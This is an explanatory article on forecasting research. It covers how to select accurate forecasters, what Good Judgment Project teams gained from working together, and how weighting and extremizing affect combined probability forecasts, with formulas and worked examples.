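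Reasoning tests have the advantage that people can take them before making any forecasts. They include number series with a missing value, visual patterns to complete, and arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that intelligence measured beforehand consistently predicted accuracy in two seasons of a later tournament. Organisers do not need to pay for such tests, since two free ones in the 2023 analysis predicted accuracy about as well as a set that included two commercial ones (0.28 against 0.27).

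CVs and questionnaires are much less useful. An advanced degree was unrelated to accuracy (0.01), and people who described themselves as more conscientious forecast slightly less accurately. In Tetlock's earlier study, "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. But the fox-hedgehog questionnaire did not predict accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, which never used it to select superforecasters.

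Researchers have designed newer tests to improve on these results. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. This is higher than the 0.74 correlation between forecasters' scores on one half of their questions and their scores on the other half. But the two correlations probably measure different things, so the preprint does not show that an hour of testing predicts accuracy better than a long track record.

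Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, looked for a way to make testing shorter. Their method chooses each new test according to how well a person did on the previous ones, as some university entrance exams do. The core of the model is a formula for the average score that people of a given ability get on a test when they reach neither its minimum nor its maximum:

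average score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ)),

where scores run from 0 to 1, θ is the person's ability, β is how easy the test is and α is how sharply it separates strong from weak people. An easy test reveals little about someone who has already solved hard problems, so the method skips it. The researchers developed the approach with 170 people recruited on Facebook and then used a separate sample of more than 1,000. They found that scores on the selected tests were closely related to forecasting performance, and that the method reduced testing time.

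People in the first sample forecast the future values of time series. Tests that involve spotting patterns in numbers may suit this task better than they suit questions about wars or elections. The method also treats the best score seen so far on each test as the maximum, so it cannot distinguish a later candidate who would beat that score from one who only matches it. The Forecasting Proficiency Test seems to have a related limitation. According to a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, it is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. An organiser with thousands of applicants could use a short test to screen out the weakest, then choose the elite from the rest once they have made enough forecasts to compare.

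## What working in teams adds

From the start, the Good Judgment Project had some forecasters work alone and others work in teams. Teams had up to 25 members in the first season and up to 15 in the second, when 60 newly promoted superforecasters formed five teams of 12.

### How the teams worked

Team members each used a shared website when it suited them. They posted links to news articles, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's arguments. Each then entered a personal forecast. The Association for Psychological Science notes that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions.

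The project also coached its teams in how to explain a forecast, criticise constructively and insist on good evidence. Its experiments therefore compare working alone with coached teamwork, and a group given only a chat room might gain less.

A team's score was the median of its members' scores. In a team of 12, this is halfway between the sixth and seventh best scores. Mellers and colleagues explain that the project chose the median over the mean to encourage harmony, since one member's very bad score then does little damage to the team's. Members also saw their own scores, so they still had a reason to forecast well.

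### The randomised experiment

In the first season, the project randomly assigned 1,593 poll participants to nine conditions. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. Within each arrangement, one group received no training, one learned to imagine different futures, and one took a module on probability. Both kinds of training lasted about 45 minutes. The probability module taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

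The project kept the most effective arrangements for the second season. It left returning forecasters in their conditions where these still existed and randomly assigned newcomers. The table shows that season's average individual Brier scores, on the 0–2 scale, for questions open for at least a month.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
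| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork lowered scores by about 20% in the middle of a question's life and by 33% to 38% in the last week. Training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8% or 9% throughout. In teams, it lowered scores by about 13% in the middle period but made no difference in the last week. Mellers and colleagues found a team advantage four years in a row.

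Team members made 1.6 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone, and answered fewer questions. The benefits of training and teamwork remained after controlling for how often people updated and when they made their first forecast. People who commented more were also more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and it may simply reflect that keen forecasters comment more.

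Superforecaster teams scored 32% lower than trained ordinary teams in the middle period and 56% lower in the last week. This gap also reflects how superforecasters were selected and how much effort they made. They made 7.8 forecasts per question.

All these figures are averages of individual scores, which can improve without making the combined forecast more accurate. If everyone in a group replaces their own forecast with the group's average, most of them will become more accurate, but the average won't change. This probably happened to some extent among the people who worked alone but saw others' forecasts. In the last week of first-season questions, those with probability training scored 0.23, compared with 0.29 for trained people who saw no one else's forecasts. Trained teams scored 0.19, so teamwork helped beyond letting people see each other's forecasts.

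At least some of that gain carried over to the combined forecasts. Team polls beat the order-book markets in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, and Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* reports that they were also the most accurate method overall.

### Bias, information and noise

To find out why these methods worked, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divided forecasters' errors into three components. They illustrate the components with a game in which a forecaster predicts the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin. With no other information, the right answer is 25%.

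- **Information:** A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary, but they vary with the truth.
- **Bias:** A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. Over many games his forecasts are too high.
- **Noise:** A forecaster who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also say 50% or 0%. Her forecasts are right on average, but their variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

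The full model treats each event as the sum of all the evidence for and against it, Z*, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster works from an imperfect version of this sum, Z. The components are then

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

and the forecast is

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information)),

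where Φ converts a point on the bell curve into a probability. If a forecaster's information is 0.45 and her evidence adds up to 0.5, she divides 0.5 by 0.74 and forecasts 75%. The formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them.

Nobody can observe Z, so the researchers estimated the components from forecasts and outcomes on 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions per comparison. Each question was open for no more than 180 days and worded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. The researchers initially assumed that all values were equally likely, then used computer simulation to find the values that fitted the data.

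They then calculated how much the expected score would improve if they changed one component at a time from the weaker group's value to the stronger group's. The result depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing and says 0% or 100% at random, which gives her an average Brier score of 0.50 on the 0–1 scale. If she gets perfect information first, her score doesn't improve until the noise is removed, so removing the noise accounts for the whole 0.50. If the noise is removed first, she says 50% every time and scores 0.25, and perfect information then accounts for the other 0.25. The researchers averaged over all possible orders, which here attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information.

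The table gives the model's estimate of each improvement and the share that comes from each component, calculated from the published contributions.

| Comparison | Improvement in expected Brier score | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 7% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Training, team members | 12% | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 14% | 59% | 26% | 14% |
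| Teamwork, trained people | 18% | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Elite teams against trained ordinary teams | 33% | 51% | 30% | 19% |

The training's designers meant it to reduce bias, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Teamwork was the only method that clearly reduced bias. The model gives only a 73% probability that the elite teams were less biased than trained ordinary teams, so the 30% in the last row is uncertain.

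The model does not capture the whole elite advantage. Trained ordinary teams actually scored 0.14 on the 0–1 scale and elite teams 0.08, a difference of roughly 40%, compared with the model's 33%. Some of what the model counts as noise could also be whatever it fails to describe. To check the model, the researchers asked people to predict the moves of computer players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with or betray the other. They gave some people more rounds to study and distorted the rounds that others saw, either at random or always towards betrayal. The model correctly detected these changes in information, noise and bias, though this was only a pilot study.

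If teamwork mostly reduces noise, an organiser might get much of the same benefit by averaging the forecasts of people who never meet. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that averaging improved untrained individuals' scores by 0.07 through noise reduction, but added bias and lost information offset 0.02 of that gain. The gains from teamwork and averaging therefore overlap. The 41% to 55% of the team gain that comes from less bias and more information is harder to get by averaging.

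This may also explain why superforecasters' individual forecasts were much less noisy, while their combined forecasts in the fourth season stood out for their discrimination. Averaging hundreds of ordinary forecasts already removes a lot of noise, so better information would account for more of the superforecasters' remaining advantage.

### When discussion makes errors alike

Discussion can combine what people know in a way that averaging their forecasts cannot. In the coin game, suppose one person knows that the first toss was heads and another knows that the second was. Each gives a 50% chance that both were heads, so their average is also 50%. If they talk, both will say 100%. Forecasts from teams that have pooled their information in this way also need less extremizing.

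Talking can spread mistakes just as easily. If a confident member misreads an article and persuades the others, their errors all point in the same direction and no longer cancel out. For n people whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of r with one another, the variance of the average's error is

individual variance × (r + (1 − r) / n).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero but r remains. In an invented example, people who work alone are typically wrong by 20 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Discussion cuts the typical error to 15 points but raises the correlation within a group to 0.6.

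| Arrangement | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people working alone | 20 | 10.3 |
| One team of 12 | 15 | 11.9 |
| 120 people working alone | 20 | 9.1 |
| One discussion among 120 people | 15 | 11.7 |
| Ten separate teams of 12 | 15 | 7.4 |

Each member of the single team forecasts more accurately than they would alone, but the team's average forecast is less accurate than that of 12 people who never spoke to each other. Ten separate teams do best because a mistake that spreads through one team doesn't reach the other nine. This assumes that the correlation between different teams' errors stays at only 0.2. The benefit shrinks if all the teams rely on the same misleading news story.

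The ACE data offer only indirect evidence of how strong this effect was. The 2022 analysis formed crowds of ten with varying proportions of teammates and people who worked alone. Averaging removed less noise as the number of teammates rose. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to team members' forecasts being less noisy to begin with. They measured how much averaging improved on a typical member's forecast, so a smaller gain does not mean that the teams' combined forecasts were worse.

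Organisers can also limit shared errors by asking each person to make a forecast without seeing anyone else's, then revise it after talking with the team. This preserves the independent opinions and still lets forecasters use shared information. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser can compare the average first forecast with the average revised one to see whether discussion helped. The 2014 experiment did not test this method, so the argument for it relies on the statistics above.

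Another option is to share evidence without sharing conclusions. The 2022 paper describes an electronics company that set up a team to collect information from departments such as finance and marketing. Each department then made its own demand forecast from the same information. Any remaining disagreements are more likely to be noise, which averaging is good at reducing.

The project's teams had some protection against conformity. Their instructions warned them about groupthink, in which a close-knit group settles on a view without properly questioning it. In Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, Mellers says that members could discuss their reasons but still submit forecasts anonymously, which she says protected dissent. According to the 2021 paper, however, teammates could see each other's predictions, and the risk of losing status made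 them more careful. According to the 2014 paper, members could reveal their forecasts, but the website did not systematically display them. Visible forecasts may discourage careless guesses, but they also make it harder to disagree.

### Teams or talent

The randomised experiment provides good evidence that coached teamwork helps ordinary forecasters. The effect on superforecasters is much harder to estimate, because the project put all of them in teams until the fourth season, when some joined a market. That market, the Supermarket, nearly matched the Superpoll, so superforecasters can produce excellent forecasts without discussing the questions.

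Teamwork may have helped despite the near tie. Traders could see from the market price what the others collectively believed, and they could profit by correcting that price, so the market might have replaced some of the benefits of a team. Some Supermarket traders had also spent the previous season in elite teams, where they may have picked up useful habits.

To isolate the effect of teamwork, the project would have needed to randomly assign superforecasters to work alone or in teams within the same kind of poll. Teamwork could help them less than it helps ordinary forecasters, because their forecasts have less noise to remove, or more, because their teammates have more to teach them.

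## Weighting and extremizing the combined forecast

Whether forecasters work alone or in teams, an organiser has to combine their probabilities into one. The Good Judgment Project's formula drops old forecasts, averages the rest with more weight on people with good records, and then extremizes the average.

### The formula step by step

Because questions stayed open for months, many forecasts were out of date at any given time. In the fourth season, the formula used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question in the sub-elite poll, but the most recent 73% in the Superpoll. Atanasov and colleagues don't explain the difference, but superforecasters updated so often that fewer of their forecasts were stale, and a smaller crowd has fewer forecasts to spare.

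An organiser can also reduce the weight of old forecasts gradually. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for every day that passed without an update, so after five days it had about 8% of its original weight.

The project's formula then weighted the remaining forecasts, mainly by each person's past accuracy. The most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one in the sub-elite teams, and about 13 times as much in the elite teams. Frequent updating, time spent on the website and high scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge also raised a person's weight, but mattered less.

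Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used a formula that made weights very unequal. They scored each forecaster from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised the score to the fourth power. A score of 0.5 became a weight of 0.0625, one sixteenth of the top forecaster's. A score of 0.1 became one ten-thousandth, so the worst forecasters had almost no influence even though they weren't removed.

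Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that about twenty questions gave the project enough of a record to weight a forecaster's predictions. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has also weighted its users by their records. An organiser could do the same with the votes of people who grade answers.

Forecasters can also be weighted by their contribution to the group's accuracy rather than by their individual accuracy. Budescu and Chen (2015) did this in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, dropping everyone whose contribution was not positive and weighting the rest. With 1,233 people and almost 200 events, this method beat unweighted averages.

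To see what weighting does, suppose that the best forecaster in a sub-elite team says 80% and ten median forecasters say 54%. The simple average is 56%. With a weight of 16 for the best forecaster and 1 for each of the others, the average becomes

(16 × 80% + 10 × 54%) / 26 = 70%.

In a crowd of hundreds, one person would have much less influence than this.

The last step extremizes the average with the formula

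extremized forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the average and a sets the strength of the push. If a is 1, nothing changes. Values above 1 move the forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer, and values below 1 move it towards 50%. The project set a at 1.5 for the sub-elite teams, which turns an average of 70% into

0.7^1.5 / (0.7^1.5 + 0.3^1.5) = 0.586 / (0.586 + 0.164) = 78%.

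With the elite teams' setting of 1.32, 70% becomes 75%. An average of exactly 50% stays where it is under any setting.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. It raises the odds to the power a. A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Raising these odds to the power 1.5 gives 3.56, which is again a probability of 78%.

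### Why averages are too cautious

Baron and colleagues were surprised to find that extremizing helped. They proposed two explanations, one about noise and the other about missing information.

Noise pulls an average towards 50% because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90. Suppose three people forecast an event whose true odds are 9 to 1. One gets the odds right, one makes them three times too high and one makes them three times too low. Their forecasts are 90%, 96% and 75%, which average 87%. The average is too low even though the errors in the odds were equally large in both directions. The median is 90%, which avoids this problem.

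The median was also too cautious, though, which noise cannot explain. Baron and colleagues argue that forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. Suppose a forecaster's evidence would justify 84% if nothing else were relevant. She suspects there are facts she hasn't seen, so she says 70%. This is sensible and may make her well calibrated. But if others in the crowd know those facts, the crowd as a whole has less reason for caution than she does. Averaging everyone's forecasts still produces one that is as cautious as a single person's.

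In their model, each forecaster multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number c between 0 and 1. Because extremizing multiplies the same logarithm by a, setting a to 1/c undoes the caution. In the example, c is 0.5, so setting a to 2 turns 70% back into 84%.

They tested these ideas on 80 yes-or-no questions from the first season. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by their self-rated expertise on the topic, then found the value of a that gave the best average Brier score.

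| Group and method | Best value of a | Score without extremizing | Score with extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. Medians needed less extremizing than means, as expected if noise distorts only the mean. Self-rated experts' forecasts needed less than non-experts', presumably because the experts thought they were missing less information. Judging by the medians, experts expressed about 56% (1/1.78) of the confidence, in log odds, that their own evidence justified, and non-experts about 43%.

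The experts' forecasts were better than the non-experts' before extremizing but worse afterward. The non-experts' forecasts had been too cautious to reflect everything they knew as a group. The difference after extremizing was small, though, and the researchers chose each value of the extremizing parameter a after seeing the outcomes.

The test also slightly overstates the benefit of extremizing. Baron and colleagues left out one question that they considered a near miss and another that seemed misleading, where the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing reduces accuracy most on questions like the misleading one. In the model, forecasters are equally likely to err on either side of the best possible forecast, which the researchers call a crucial assumption that still needs testing.

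Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, handle noise differently, by converting each forecast into the logarithm of its odds, averaging the logarithms and then extremizing the result. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so errors in both directions can cancel out. In the three-person example, this method gives exactly 90%. It has only one parameter to estimate, and it beat several common methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people.

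To average log odds, an organiser has to replace forecasts of 0% and 100%, whose log odds are infinite, with slightly less certain ones. In the fourth season of ACE, averaging log odds and averaging probabilities gave almost the same accuracy for the project's Superpoll, with Brier scores of 0.157 and 0.156 respectively.

### How much to extremize

The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and three people each have a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33. Someone who knew all three would multiply the odds by 2.33 three times, giving odds of 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%, so a must be 3 to bring it to 93%. In general, when the forecasters have n independent pieces of evidence of equal strength, the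 correct value of a is n.

If all three people got their 70% from the same news article, there is only one piece of evidence, so the correct forecast is 70%, and a should be 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* presents a model of partial overlap in which the best amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share.

By this simple reasoning, the project's setting of a = 1.5 treats a crowd of 430 people as if they had one and a half independent pieces of evidence between them. The real reasons for the low value are more complicated, because some forecasters are overconfident and the formula has already removed old forecasts and favoured skilled people before it extremizes. But the value still suggests that most members of a large crowd read much the same news.

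The elite teams' lower setting of 1.32 could also reflect superforecasters sharing more information with one another and making less cautious forecasts. These causes are hard to separate because the project fitted the setting to their combined effect.

*Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, applies the argument by advising people who read several briefings on the same topic to check whether the briefings use different evidence or all rely on the same sources. Agreement among the briefings is a reason for more confidence only if their evidence differs.

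### The formula against a prediction market

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, team polls beat an order-book market only with the project's formula. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison excluded superforecasters, so they cannot explain the result.

In both seasons of the study, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. With the full formula, the team polls' errors were 10% to 20% smaller than the market's, according to Atanasov. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

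The simple average was at a disadvantage because a market already makes some of the adjustments that polls need a formula for. Traders who have done well have more money to bet, so they influence the price more. New information changes the price as soon as someone trades on it, whereas a simple average keeps counting the forecasts of people who haven't logged in for weeks.

The market had its own weaknesses, including its order-book design. Atanasov also notes that the study used hundreds of traders betting play money, and that thousands betting real money might do better.

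The polls and markets in that study had different participants, although the project had assigned them at random. Dana and colleagues got both kinds of forecast from the same 535 market traders, who had to state the probability of an event before placing an order. The results on 113 yes-or-no questions were as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
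| Market prices | 0.227 |
| Stated probabilities with the full formula | 0.210 |
| Stated probabilities and prices combined | 0.210 |

The formula lowered the score of the stated probabilities by 26% compared with their simple average. It used only the latest 20% of the forecasts and set a to 2, both chosen with data from other forecasters in an earlier season. Much of this gain may have come from dropping old forecasts, which the simple average counted as much as new ones.

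The formula's lead over market prices was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Combining the stated probabilities with prices gave the same average score as the formula, but the improvement over prices was significant (p = 0.004), probably because the combined forecast was more consistent from question to question. The traders therefore knew something that market prices did not fully reflect. However, they could see those prices when they stated their probabilities, so the study does not show that a poll would do this well without a market.

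### Two checks from the fourth season

The project's formula might have given the elite crowd an unfair advantage in the fourth season, for example if its settings suited superforecasters better. Atanasov and colleagues checked this by replacing the formula with a simple average of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Crowd | Simple average | Full formula | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpoll | 0.166 | 0.156 | 6% |
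| Sub-elite team poll | 0.228 | 0.203 | 11% |

The formula narrowed the gap because it helped the sub-elite crowd more. That crowd probably gained more because it had more weak forecasters and more stale forecasts, and the formula discounts both.

The elite crowd's simple average also beat the full formula applied to the larger crowd. Atanasov and colleagues put this difference at 15%, although the scores in the table imply 18%. An organiser with good forecasters can therefore get most of the benefit by simply averaging their forecasts.

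Weighting is a milder form of selection, since it keeps every forecaster but gives the best ones most of the weight. If the larger crowd had included the superforecasters, the formula might have given them enough weight for the combined forecast to do about as well as the Superpoll.

The project had extremized the Superpoll's forecasts but not the Supermarket's prices. In the other check, Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices too, using the Superpoll's setting of 1.32. This lowered the Supermarket's Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161 and removed about 70% of the Superpoll's lead.

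This was a fairly realistic test because an organiser could have chosen 1.32 in advance, as it was the best setting for prices in the third season's market with an automated market maker. The best setting in hindsight, 1.75, would have lowered the score only a little further, to 0.158.

Extremizing improved the Supermarket's average score but made its bad forecasts worse. The standard deviation of its scores across questions rose from 0.242 to 0.273 with a setting of 1.32, and to 0.301 with 1.75.

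### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

Extremizing an average forecast from 70% to 78% improves the Brier score by 0.08 if the event happens but worsens it by 0.24 if it does not, so one event that doesn't happen cancels out the gains from almost three that do. The change improves the score on average only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than 74% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

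The true rate can easily fall below this level when forecasters share a mistake. If everyone believes the same false report, their average may be 70% for an unlikely event. The formula uses only the average, so it raises this 70% as much as it would raise a 70% based on many independent pieces of evidence, even though the shared error is a reason for less confidence.

Extremizing can make a forecast worse even when forecasters don't share a mistake, because unlikely events sometimes happen. When Baron and colleagues considered fitting a separate value of a to each question, they found that some of the best values would have been negative. A negative value turns a forecast of 70% into one below 50%. Nobody can know in advance which questions need a negative value, so an organiser has to choose one setting that works well on average, even though it will sometimes do harm.

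A setting that worked before may also stop working. The best values of *a* in this section range from 1.32 to 3.08, depending on the forecasters, the method and the season. If forecasters become bolder after training, or start to discuss the questions, an old setting will make the combined forecast too extreme. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

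To guard against this, the project chose its settings with the elastic net, a statistical method that penalizes large adjustments unless the data clearly support them. An organiser with only a few dozen past questions should be even more cautious, because one or two surprises could change the best setting considerably.

The formula also treats 50% as the starting point for every question, which is often wrong. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time, and that two people with separate evidence both forecast 20%. Each piece of evidence has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Someone with both pieces would apply this factor twice and forecast 36%. The usual formula with a = 2 wrongly lowers the forecast to 6%.

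*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* defines extremizing as moving the average forecast away from the base rate (how often such events normally happen) rather than away from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* likewise describes the correct direction as directly away from the prior probability. But the base rate for an unusual political event may be little more than a guess.

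The first of these papers also proposes a method that can make an average less extreme. On several public data sets, it did so in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. Such disagreement suggests the evidence is mixed, so there is less reason to make the average more extreme.

Another objection is that the right method depends on why experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. If one of them is right and there is no way to tell which, the best estimate is the simple average, 5.5%. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%, and extremizing the simple average with an a of 1.5 gives 1.4%. Both methods make sense when people have different evidence about the same event, but less sense when they have seen the same evidence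 and one of them has misunderstood it.

Some newer methods try to measure shared information directly by asking forecasters an extra question. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) asks each person for an estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. People's guesses about their peers rely largely on information they think everyone has. Suppose a crowd's average forecast is 60%, but its members expect the average to be only 55%. Many of them must have private evidence that points to a higher probability. The simple average gives too little weight to that evidence, so the combined forecast should probably be above 60%.

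This method works for one-off forecasts with no track records, so an organiser can use it before finding out which forecasters are good. But it depends on people being able to guess what others think, and it makes every question take longer to answer.

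## How many people, and how good

Weighting and extremizing improve a combined forecast after people have given their answers. Before that, an organiser has to decide how many people to ask and how selective to be. Both decisions depend on how much of the error the forecasters share.

If n equally accurate people make forecasts and the organiser averages them, the expected squared error of the average is

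S + I / n,

where S is shared error, which everyone in the group has in common, and I is each person's own error, which is unrelated to anyone else's. This is the earlier formula for correlated errors in a shorter form: S is the individual variance times the correlation r, and I is the rest.

Error here means a forecast's distance from the best possible forecast, which nobody can observe. But the difference between two groups' squared errors equals the expected difference between their Brier scores on the 0–1 scale, because chance adds the same amount to both scores on average.

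Adding people reduces only the second term, the individual error. A group of five already removes 80% of that error, and a group of ten removes 90%.

### Two invented examples

The following two examples use invented numbers. In both, elite forecasters have a shared error of 0.010 and an individual error of 0.020, while ordinary forecasters have an individual error of 0.060. The ordinary forecasters' shared error is 0.016 in the first example and 0.010 in the second.

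| People in the group | Elite | Ordinary, first example (S = 0.016) | Ordinary, second example (S = 0.010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 400 | 0.01005 | 0.01615 | 0.01015 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

In the first example, four elite forecasters beat an ordinary crowd of any size, because their error is 0.015 and the crowd's never falls below 0.016. Three elite forecasters would have an error of 0.0167, and a crowd of more than 90 would beat them.

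In the second example, 400 ordinary forecasters (0.01015) beat 20 elite ones (0.011). Each elite forecaster contributes as much as three ordinary ones, so 20 of them only match a crowd of 60.

Whether a small elite team beats a large crowd therefore depends on whether selection lowers shared error. Selection might lower it if people with good records notice evidence that most of the crowd misses, but it might not if everyone relies on the same news reports. It could even raise shared error if the chosen people all think alike.

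In these examples, an organiser who picks the 400 forecasters when the 20 elite forecasters would have been better loses 0.00515. That is about six times the 0.00085 lost by making the opposite mistake.

### Small groups picked from larger ones

In *The wisdom of select crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) tested ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the answers of the top few. In simulations and in 90 existing data sets, groups of five were very accurate across a wide range of settings.

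An early draft of this work, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), covers 40 laboratory data sets in which nearly 1,400 people estimated things such as temperatures, distances and prices. It also covers roughly 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. Groups of three to six people almost always beat the person with the best record, and they did at least as well as the average of the whole panel.

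One expert is not enough, because a good record may be luck. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in the second half of 2005, but in the next six months he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. A group of five can still forecast well if one member was chosen for a lucky record.

Many people underestimate how much averaging helps. Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about a committee of five who forecast attendance at film screenings, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the adults answered 30, which would be right only if all five forecasters always erred in the same direction.

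The panels in these studies were small, so they provide little evidence about crowds of hundreds or thousands. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) used a much larger crowd, the players of an online fantasy football game. Each player, called a manager, picks a team of real Premier League footballers and names one of them captain each week. The captain's points count double.

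The researchers treated each choice of captain as a vote for the footballer who would score the most points that week. They had all 38 weekly choices from the 2012/13 season for 61,635 managers who had also played in earlier seasons. They ranked these managers by how many seasons they had played and how well they had done. They set the weights of these two factors using earlier seasons and different managers, so the ranking did not benefit from hindsight.

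| Who chooses the captain | Captain's points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager picked at random | 212 |
| One manager picked at random from the top 100 | 277 |
| Vote of all 61,635 managers | about 280 |
| Vote of any top-ranked group of up to 10,000 | over 300 |

A vote of 30 random managers did about as well as a vote of all 61,635. The formula S + I / n describes averages rather than votes, but votes follow the same pattern, and after a few dozen people, nearly all the remaining error is shared. Choosing better managers raised the score further, even when the group was as large as the top 10,000, or about 16% of all managers.

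Only 7% of those 10,000 managers scored more than 300 points with their own captains, so the group did much better than its typical member. Very small groups gave more erratic results because one or two votes could change the captain. The study covers only one season, and a gain of about 20 points over 38 choices could partly be luck.

Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when one more voter helps. Suppose people vote on a yes-or-no question and err independently. A person's edge is their probability of being right minus 50%. Adding someone with edge e to a group of k people with average edge μ improves the majority vote when

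e / μ ≥ √(k² + k) − k.

The right-hand side is about 0.41 when k is 1 and approaches 0.5 as the group grows, so a newcomer needs at least about half the group's average edge. If the members are right 70% of the time on average, adding someone who is right 60% of the time helps, but adding someone who is right 59% of the time makes the vote slightly less accurate. The same rule applies to majority votes of graders.

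In one example, the best person is right 80% of the time, and each further person's edge over chance is 2% smaller than the last person's. The vote is most accurate with 61 people, even though the 100th person is still right about 54% of the time. With thousands of voters, the vote is less accurate than the best person alone.

These results assume that everyone's vote counts equally. Weighting can prevent the harm, but the organiser has to estimate the weights from limited records. Huang, Broomell and Golman therefore warn in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that a weighted average is not guaranteed to beat a simple one.

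### Choosing people who correct the crowd

Selection is most likely to lower shared error if it favours people who are right when the crowd is wrong. Budescu and Chen's contribution score is designed to find them. They first put the crowd's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100:

crowd's score = 100 − 50 × Brier score on the 0–2 scale.

A forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 75. A person's contribution is the difference their forecast makes to this score, averaged over the questions they answered.

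In an invented example, four people say 40%, a fifth says 80%, and the event happens. The average is 48%, which scores 73. Without the fifth person, the average would be 40%, which scores 64, so her contribution is +9. Without one of the other four, the average would be 50%, which scores 75, so each of them contributes −2.

Individual scores are less informative about who improves the crowd's forecast when people's forecasts are very similar, because nearly everyone scores well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. According to *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, contribution scores give more credit to people who do well on questions where most of the crowd does poorly.

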